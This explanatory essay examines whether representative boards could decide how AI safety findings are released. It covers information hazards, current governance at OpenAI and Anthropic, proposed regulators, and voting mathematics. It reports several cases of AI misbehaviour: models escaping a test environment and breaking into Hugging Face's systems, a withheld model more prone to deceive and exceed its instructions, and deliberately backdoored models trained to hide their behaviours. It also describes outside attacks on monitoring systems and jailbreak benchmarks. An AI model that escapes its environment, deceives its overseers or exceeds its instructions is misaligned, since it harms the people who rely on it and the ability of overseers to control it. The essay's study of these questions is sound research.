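# Can Representative Boards Make Good Release Decisions for AI Safety Research?

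## What is a release decision, and what makes a board representative?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and of how to prevent it. Publishing some of its findings could also do harm, so somebody has to decide what to release. A release decision is a choice about whether, when, to whom and in what form to make a finding, dataset, piece of code or model available. At present, the people who did the work, or their employers, mostly make that choice. One alternative is a board whose members come from industry, universities, government, civil society and the public. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University proposed a review board for large AI models.

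A safety team might find that requests phrased in a certain way get many AI models, from several companies, to give answers they were trained to refuse. If the team publishes everything, every developer learns of the weakness at once, and so does anyone who wants the forbidden answers. If it warns the developers privately, some will repair their models in days and others in months, and nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. If it tells no one, the weakness stays unfixed until someone else finds it.

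Flaws like this one occur in practice. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call them universal flaws in *FLARE-AI*, and report that researchers whose findings affected several developers asked them on multiple occasions where to report responsibly. The answer was often several places at once. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms asked for different information (one had 53 fields, another 7) and that recipients did not pass reports on by default. Someone who takes the middle course of warning privately therefore still has to work out who needs to know.

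### What a team can release, and how

The team in the example could publish several things separately: a paper that explains the weakness, the test prompts that trigger it, the evaluation results (how often the prompts worked on each model), and the code that turns an ordinary request into one that exploits the weakness. It might also have trained a model with a deliberate flaw so that others can practise finding or repairing it.

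Researchers sometimes release models that they have deliberately made flawed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models in which they had planted hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and which they had trained not to confess. They also released the training data and the code for making more. Earlier work offered only a handful of such models, too few to tell which detection methods work in general. Averaged over the detection tools, an automated investigator identified the planted behaviour in 51% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest, where most of the tools did worse than plain conversation. These results suggest that a researcher who had only the easy models would have been too confident in the tools. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model meant for the public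 could presumably use the same recipe.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made finer distinctions about what to publish in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons is a consortium that publishes standard tests of AI systems, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals. The group tried known jailbreaks on eight downloadable models and reported that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without the jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. It published each model's overall grade and the pooled results of all eight models for each type of harm. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and each model's results by type of harm, and it reserves the full record for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The group wanted to prevent misuse, but also to keep developers from training their models on the test prompts, which would leave the test measuring very little.

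A research team has several options between full publication and silence. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, sort the choices by content (what goes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Redaction changes the content; for example, a team might publish its paper without the working prompts. Delay changes the timing and makes sense mainly if somebody uses the time, as when a software company fixes a bug before its finder announces it. Controlled access limits distribution of the sensitive material to vetted people, who receive it on agreed terms. Staged release makes something available in steps, with checks before each wider step. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, while the company and outside partners studied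 possible harms.

That history comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which sorts access to a model into six levels: fully closed, in staged release, hosted on the developer's own servers, open to queries from other people's software, downloadable, and fully open with its training data and code. The most important step is making a model downloadable, because the developer can then no longer watch for misuse or cut users off. Developers can't always keep a model at an intermediate level. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, leaked 12 days after the first hosted release.

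Teams mix these options. The researchers on *DACE* (2026), a project on making language models more robust to attack, withheld the weights of their attacking model, published an archive of attacks without the operational details, and required a non-misuse agreement for access to the complete archive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adds another option, in which a team can publicly register that it is restricting something and why, then release the material once the risk has fallen.

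### Why publishing can harm, and why withholding can too

The main danger is what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, either because the information harms people or because it enables someone to harm them. Several of his subtypes apply to the shared weakness. The working prompts are a data hazard. The news that one trick works on many models is an idea hazard, since a capable attacker can work out the rest. If the trick has already been posted on an obscure forum, a prominent paper about it still creates an attention hazard, because attackers now know where to look. Redacting the prompts reduces the data hazard but not the other two. Clumsy secrecy can even increase the attention hazard, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is worth having.

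Dual-use research is research meant for good ends that someone could also use directly to do harm. The word "directly" matters because nearly any knowledge eventually helps someone do something bad. The US government's 2024 policy on risky biology, quoted in the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, covered work whose results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) doubt that anyone can draw such a line sharply, partly because the hazard depends on who is likely to misuse the result. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know a result that is easy to find, or soon will, so publishing it does little harm and helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may never find even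 an easy result on their own. Jailbreaks seem closer to the second case, since pasting a prompt doesn't require a laboratory.

Withholding research can also do harm, as an example from Lewis and colleagues shows. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, "type H", and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antidote was known. But the restriction meant that few groups could work on an antidote. When other laboratories eventually obtained the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. Secrecy had delayed both this correction and work on a defence. The original alarm did have some basis, because neutralisation was between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient than for the reference toxins, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*.

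Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims, such as an AI developer's assertion that its model is safe enough to release, are often the hardest for outsiders to reproduce. They propose confidential review for material too dangerous to publish. If even that is impossible, under their proposal the developer may still report the claim but may not use it to justify a release. Charnock and colleagues, whose work the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers, argue that limited access makes outside evaluators miss more problems.

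In computer security, people who find bugs routinely tell the vendor first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe, whose 2020 paper the same survey discusses, warned against importing that practice wholesale into AI, because whether disclosure favours attackers or defenders varies from field to field. A software vendor can usually send out a repair, but nobody can do this for a downloadable model already in circulation, so a period of private warning may be much less useful. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that restriction can also leave control over AI with a few rich laboratories, which may cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

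### Three meanings of "representative"

If neither openness nor secrecy is safe as a general policy, someone must judge each release individually, and the proposal is to have a representative board do it. People use "representative" in three senses, and a board can satisfy one while failing the others.

A board may represent interest groups, such as AI developers or consumer organisations, by giving each group seats for delegates who speak for it. Faced with the shared weakness, a developers' delegate would probably press for time to fix it, and a consumer delegate for an early warning. This arrangement brings such conflicts into the open, but someone also has to decide which groups to include and how many seats each deserves.

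A board may instead represent the relevant kinds of knowledge. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (Partnership on AI, 2021) recommends a separate review of risky papers by experts from several disciplines, because judging consequences takes different skills from judging scientific merit. These experts speak only for themselves. A board is representative in the full sense only if it gives some of its seats to sectors or affected groups. If all its members are chosen for their technical knowledge, it is an expert panel, however many disciplines it covers.

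Finally, a board may be a random sample of the public, somewhat like a jury. Its lay members, who are neither specialists nor employees of the organisation under review, have no product to defend, but they need time to learn the subject. A small random sample can also miss a group entirely. If a tenth of the public belongs to some group, the chance that a random board of 12 includes nobody from it is 0.9¹², or about 28%. With 100 members the chance falls below one in 30,000, but a board that large cannot easily meet at short notice or keep a secret.

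A board's decisions may be binding or advisory, whoever sits on it. Those who receive a binding decision must carry it out, but they may overrule an advisory one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since overhauled, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards and OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject them. MLCommons took advice more informally, by showing its preliminary results and disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts. Child-safety experts thought that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, but a member organisation suggested publishing such sensitive figures only with margins of error. MLCommons, which kept the final decision, withheld the figures for this release because the benchmark could not yet supply adequate margins.

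A board needs leverage over people to make its decisions binding. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the successor to the 2024 biology policy, uses funding as leverage by barring federal money for the most dangerous work. An AI researcher can post a paper or a model online without anyone's consent, so a board could bind only those who had agreed beforehand or who depended on it for something, such as funding or a place at a conference. Its rules would also have to specify whether work is released or withheld when members cannot agree.

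### Four tests of a board

One can judge a board by its accuracy, its speed, its consistency and its legitimacy. Accuracy means few errors of two kinds. In a wrongful release the board lets out something whose harm outweighs its benefit; in a wrongful withholding it holds back something whose benefit outweighs its harm. Both have to count, because a board that refuses everything never makes a wrongful release. Let *p* be the probability that release would do more harm than good, *R* the cost of a wrongful release and *W* the cost of a wrongful withholding. Releasing then has an expected cost of *pR* and withholding one of (1 − *p*)*W*, so release is the better choice when

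*p* < *W* / (*R* + *W*).

Suppose two members agree that *p* is 20%. One thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful withholding, which puts the threshold at 10%, and votes to withhold. The other thinks it is twice as bad, which puts the threshold at 33%, and votes to release. Neither has made a factual mistake. Maple and colleagues in effect chose a high *R* by judging their material by its worst realistic harm and treating each disclosure as irreversible, since nobody can recall a published result. Redaction and controlled access give a board more than two harms to compare, but the disagreement over how to weigh them remains.

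Speed matters because withholding research often only delays similar work. At a dinner in March 2019, AI researchers acted as the review panel of an imaginary company whose breakthrough could be misused. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded from the exercise, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, that refusing to publish may hold back similar work for only a few months or years, because other laboratories are close behind. If a board deliberates for most of that period, its decision will make little difference. And if the material stays private during the review, a slow board is in effect withholding it, even if it later approves release, which delays developers who could have been repairing their models.

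A consistent board treats like cases alike. Leibowicz and colleagues afterwards surveyed 20 researchers, a sample they call unscientific. The researchers split between near-total openness, review before publication and sharing within trusted groups, but agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards across the field. The teams already described were not bound by such standards, and each decided for itself what to release. Sheshadri and colleagues released their flawed models in full, while the *DACE* researchers withheld their attacking model. There may be a good reason for the difference, as a model built to attack other models is more directly useful to an attacker.

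A body has legitimacy when the people its decisions affect believe it has the right to make them. It can decide correctly and still lack legitimacy. When OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2, some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Even if OpenAI was right about the risk, it could have failed to persuade them because it was judging its own work. Whittlestone and Ovadya hope that established procedures would give such decisions legitimacy, and legitimacy may be the strongest reason to put outsiders on a board.

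One can measure speed from dates, test consistency by giving two panels the same file, and assess legitimacy by asking people. Accuracy is much harder to measure because nobody can observe the harm or good that an unpublished paper would have done. Even after a paper is published, it can be unclear whether releasing it was right. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that mousepox virus with one added gene killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might modify smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, while others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. No attack with modified smallpox has followed, but that could be because publication was safe, or because it was dangerous and nobody happened to exploit it.

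The missing evidence is also uneven, because a board will hear about some of its wrongful releases but hardly any of its wrongful withholdings. A board that learns from complaints will therefore probably withhold more over time. The botulinum case is unusual because other laboratories eventually obtained the organism and could check the original alarm. A public register of restrictions, like the one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would make more such checks possible, though years late, but it would not reveal the harm that a board had prevented. Anyone comparing boards therefore has to rely on indirect measures of accuracy, such as whether independent reviewers agree and whether a board's reasons hold up against later evidence.

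## Who decides on release in AI today?

As of late 2026, the company that builds an AI model decides whether to release it. No US agency has to approve the model first, and the people who can overrule a company's executives are mostly directors of the same company or of the non-profit that controls it. Researchers usually decide whether to publish their findings, but if their work required access to a company's private systems, the company also has a say.

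### OpenAI's committee and GPT-6.1 Astra

At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. That decision stands unless the Safety and Security Committee overrules it. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general set out its powers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

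Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits only on the foundation's board, but many of its other directors also sit on the company's. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined in September 2026. He is a director of the foundation and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Members serve as directors of the foundation, not as delegates of users, governments or other affected groups, so the committee is not a representative board.

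Christiano is an unusually worried director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he warned that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Someone who thinks the stakes are that high will presumably favour withholding a model even when harm from it seems unlikely. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can verify little about the committee because, as Aprill pointed out, companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

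Nineteen days after Christiano's statement, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

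Both accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI, and neither mentions the committee. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral". Under the company's procedure, the decision belonged to Altman or his designate, and it is unclear whether the committee pressed for it. The episode shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests, but very little about how the committee uses its power.

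Jackson thinks the decision was probably right but objects to OpenAI making it. A company gains from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Rivals may also be less careful, particularly those trying to catch up. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI is open about problems, because its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data and the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

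The point about rivals would hold even if everyone at OpenAI were honest and careful. If one company withholds a dangerous model and another releases a similar one a month later, the first company's decision protects the public for only a month. A single body deciding for both companies could withhold both models, but it would need the test results that OpenAI's staff had. Jackson's argument also supports a government regulator at least as well as it supports a board drawn from several sectors.

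### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets outsiders choose most of its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, appoints four of the seven directors and can remove them. Shareholders elect the other three.

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of those three directors. The trust can still appoint a majority of the board. The offering increased the commercial pressure on the company without giving the new investors control, and changing this arrangement would require several parties to agree.

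Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for management to defer to the board. The trustees could replace four directors after a release they thought reckless, and the new majority could presumably make the company withdraw the model. Anthropic hosts its models and can cut off access, but people would already have used the model by then. OpenAI's committee has a stated power to stop a particular model before release, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent.

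Frazier also called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could keep the trust faithful to the company's mission or make it less independent of the people it is supposed to check. Formal powers can also be weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back within days. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how the trustees would behave in a dispute over a release.

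### Who decides whether to publish findings?

Researchers who study publicly available models need no company's permission to publish, but employees generally need their employer's. Outsiders who test unreleased models sign contracts, and OpenAI published extracts from some of them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under these terms, testers may use their results in academic papers only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. All output from unreleased models is confidential, including the testers' own results. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

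OpenAI says the purposes of this review are to protect confidential information and to check facts. It also says that payment never depends on a tester's results, and gives three examples of reports that testers published after review. But neither purpose has much to do with harm to the public. A reviewer who applied only those two criteria would have to approve an accurate paper on a dangerous jailbreak if it contained nothing confidential, and could block a harmless paper that revealed a trade secret.

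Conference ethics review considers harm. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, technical reviewers can flag a paper, ethics reviewers then write an advisory opinion on it, and the programme chairs decide whether to accept it. The chairs can only keep a paper out of the conference. Authors may post a paper online before review, so a dangerous result can be public before any ethics reviewer has read it.

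The newest arrangements let outside evaluators work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the first of these "embedded assessments" to March 2026. One person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

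After that incident the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI named its first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. It agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and approves the staff who take part. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab has editorial control over its report, but that OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be removed. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

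The second restriction could matter more. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, and the Hugging Face break-in involved internal models, so it may be unable to publish its most important results. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, will receive the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, but it describes no appeal beyond the committee.

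Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has somewhat different terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers would know that something was missing, but they would still have to guess how serious it was.

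Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

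Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and a narrow right to redact. Evaluators would say when a redaction affects their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that failed. Apollo's terms match the advice about unfavourable findings. Transluce's terms are looser, because "other non-public information" could cover almost anything an evaluator sees inside a company.

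Some delay before publication serves the public. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before the findings appear. As with software bugs, this makes sense for a weakness in a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can repair. Allowing time for repairs is a poor reason to delay a finding that the company cannot act on, or one that other developers need as soon as possible.

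### The bodies now planned

In 2026, companies and officials proposed several new bodies to oversee AI developers. The proposals focus on models and company practices, and none would have a board decide whether a safety team may publish a jailbreak or a deliberately flawed model. They differ considerably in who would sit on the body, who would pay for it, and whether it could stop a release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for the strongest body. In June 2026 he published an essay alongside a policy framework from Anthropic that proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that under this plan the government could block the release of a model that failed its tests, or reverse a past release. Public officials and their technical staff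 would make the decisions, presumably with mainly public funding. Such a regulator would answer Jackson's objection, but it would not be a representative board, since other sectors would have no seats.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a blueprint that also called for compulsory government testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, would run the tests but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. As Khan points out, the requirement would restrain developers only if the center had enough staff and equipment to test every major model on time.

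Khan also points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint, such as loss of control, and that the blueprint would have the center develop its methods with the companies it tests. The measurement problem would be harder for Amodei's regulator, because an agency that blocks a product has to defend a particular test and threshold, perhaps in court, while one that only gives advice can report that its results are uncertain.

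On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a mixture of industry and public control modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and answers to a federal agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, it would be required for deploying a model in the United States. Even then, it is unclear whether the body could block the release of a model that failed the tests.

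Of these plans, Hassabis's comes closest to a representative board. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives, and an AI body modelled on FINRA would presumably have a similar majority. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, because they doubt that foreign governments or the public would otherwise trust the results. But they don't think seats are enough, because plans of this type assume industry funding, which risks capture. They want only non-industry money to pay for writing the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests.

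They also warn that a body that tests every leading model before release will eventually discover something that would help an attacker, and that its files will be a prime target for spies. They propose fixing three levels of disclosure at the start. Everyone would see the ratings, the developer would get detailed findings, and people with security clearance would get classified details of dangerous abilities. Agreeing on this form of controlled access before anyone knows what the tests will find leaves less to argue about in a crisis, though someone would still have to decide which level each finding belonged to.

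Hassabis's own company has since joined a plan with less government involvement. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were preparing a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

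The September reports named neither a chief executive nor a board, though a working group had considered several well-known people for the top job. The FINRA model suggests that member companies would fund the authority. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law authorizes it to. A private authority would have only the powers its members gave it by contract, and a company that disliked a ruling might be able to leave.

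The White House already has a weak agreement with developers. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September and agreed in early December on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

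Each company chooses its auditor and presumably pays the bill. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The accord also sets no deadline for the audits, so an auditor could finish after a model had gone on sale without anyone having broken a promise. The government's side consists of a task force of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the accord gives it no power to stop a release. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter in one respect, because it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. The accord's independent board committees will similarly review whether a company has kept its commitments. A company could keep them and still release a model that its committee would have held back.

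## Why might a mixed board judge better or worse than one team?

Suppose nine research teams independently discover the same jailbreak, and each has to judge whether publishing it would be harmful, meaning it would do more harm than good. Each team judges honestly but is wrong 20% of the time, whether the finding is harmful or harmless. Suppose also, for now, that their mistakes are independent, so one team's error makes another's no more likely. A team deciding alone would release 20% of harmful findings and withhold 20% of harmless ones. Nine teams judging together can do far better or far worse, depending on how they combine their judgements and how often they make the same mistakes.

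### When any holder can release

If each team may publish on its own, a harmful jailbreak stays private only if all nine teams judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so the jailbreak gets out about 87% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any of several people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, so this can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

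In their more general model, an action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, one person would wrongly act 16% of the time, but among four people somebody would act about half the time. The average estimate may be accurate, but the highest one determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

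The hydrogen bomb may be an example. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

A team can correct for the curse on its own by asking how good release would look if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, a team that is the only one able to release should do so whenever it estimates the value of release to be above zero. With two such teams, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and with four, an estimate of 1. But a team that has just found a jailbreak rarely knows how many others have found it, so it can't easily tell which threshold to use. The teams could instead pool their evidence, although with an information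 hazard, telling the other teams may be the step in dispute. They could also let one person decide for all of them, such as the tallest, an example from Bostrom and colleagues. This would bring the error back down to 20%.

A majority vote does better still, because it also cancels out individual mistakes. The nine judges release a harmful jailbreak only if at least five are wrong, which happens 2% of the time. However, the vote helps only if the holders obey it. If one team follows its own judgement instead, a harmful jailbreak gets out 21% of the time. A board that reviews only one company's findings has the same weakness, because every other holder is still free to publish.

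Bostrom and colleagues admit it is unclear whether history would have gone better if people had deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this admission. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them towards the right amount of independence. They think the danger has probably grown because science now rewards whoever publishes first. That seems right for academic researchers, but employees of AI companies, who usually need permission to publish, may already be too cautious.

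### How many votes should release require?

If all nine judges must agree to a release, the board almost never releases a finding wrongly, because all nine would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is about one in two million. But any one judge can block a harmless finding by mistake, so the board withholds 87% of harmless findings. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the rest support.

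The number of votes a board should require for release depends on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful withholding. Suppose half of all findings are harmful. If the judges vote 5–4 for release, four votes on each side cancel out, and the one remaining vote leaves a 20% chance that the finding is harmful. After a 6–3 vote, the chance is 1.5%. A board that considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a wrongful withholding should release only when the chance of harm is below 10%, so it should require six votes. Unanimity would be the best rule only if a wrongful release were more than 16,000 times as bad, because the chance of harm after an 8–1 vote is about one in 16,000. The board needs fewer votes if harmful findings are rarer. If one finding in ten is harmful, the chance of harm after a 5–4 vote is 2.7%.

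### What shared errors do

These figures all assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the nine judges decide independently only half the time, and the rest of the time they all reach the same judgement, which is still wrong 20% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 11% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 2%).

| Votes needed to release | Harmful released (independent errors) | Harmless withheld (independent errors) | Harmful released (alike half the time) | Harmless withheld (alike half the time) |
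|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | almost 0 | 53% | 10% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% | 10% | 23% |
| 9 | almost 0 | 87% | 10% | 53% |

When judges share errors, no voting rule gets wrongful releases below 10%, however many votes it requires. A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence. If half of all findings are harmful and the judges are independent, a finding released by a 9–0 vote has about a one in 260,000 chance of being harmful. If they judge alike half the time, the chance is 18%, hardly better than with one judge. Shared errors do reduce the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one of nine teams releases a harmful finding falls from 87% to 53%, because teams that think alike make fewer separate decisions.

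The classic argument for large groups depends on the same assumption. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. If each member is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and their judgements are independent, the chance that a majority of *n* members is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

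Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. For odd *n*, this chance rises toward certainty as the group grows if *p* is above one half, and falls if *p* is below one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". Secret ballots don't make votes independent, because people who never influence each other can still be wrong for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared distractions such as noise or heat. It also describes a more realistic theorem in which a group improves as it grows but never becomes infallible. A very large group will almost certainly be right if the shared evidence points the right way, and wrong if it is misleading. A board that relied on the first report about type H botulinum toxin would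 probably have agreed to withhold the sequence, whether it had nine members or 900.

A mixed board could judge better than a team of similar experts because its members draw on different sources and so share fewer mistakes. For example, if the experts are each wrong 20% of the time and judge alike half the time, their majority is wrong 11% of the time. If the mixed board's members are each wrong 25% of the time but judge alike only a fifth of the time, their majority is wrong 9% of the time. The mixed board loses this advantage if its members are each wrong 30% of the time, because its majority is then wrong 14% of the time. Variety can therefore make up for some loss of individual accuracy, but not much.

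Seats for different sectors don't guarantee this variety. Nine people from nine organisations may all depend on the same file, written by the team that wants to publish. Discussion can help members learn what the others know, though in experiments groups often dwell on what everyone already knew. It also makes members more alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the benefit usually outweighs this drawback, because better-informed members are more often right, but notes that discussion can also spread misleading evidence or give too much influence to a confident member with poor judgment.

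### Numbers against competence

A larger board can easily judge worse than a smaller one if its members know less. Nine independent members who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority 73% of the time. Five independent specialists who are each right 75% of the time reach it 90% of the time. Even if the specialists always agreed with one another, they would be right 75% of the time, the same as one specialist alone and still slightly better than the larger board. Matching five independent specialists would take about 40 of the weaker members.

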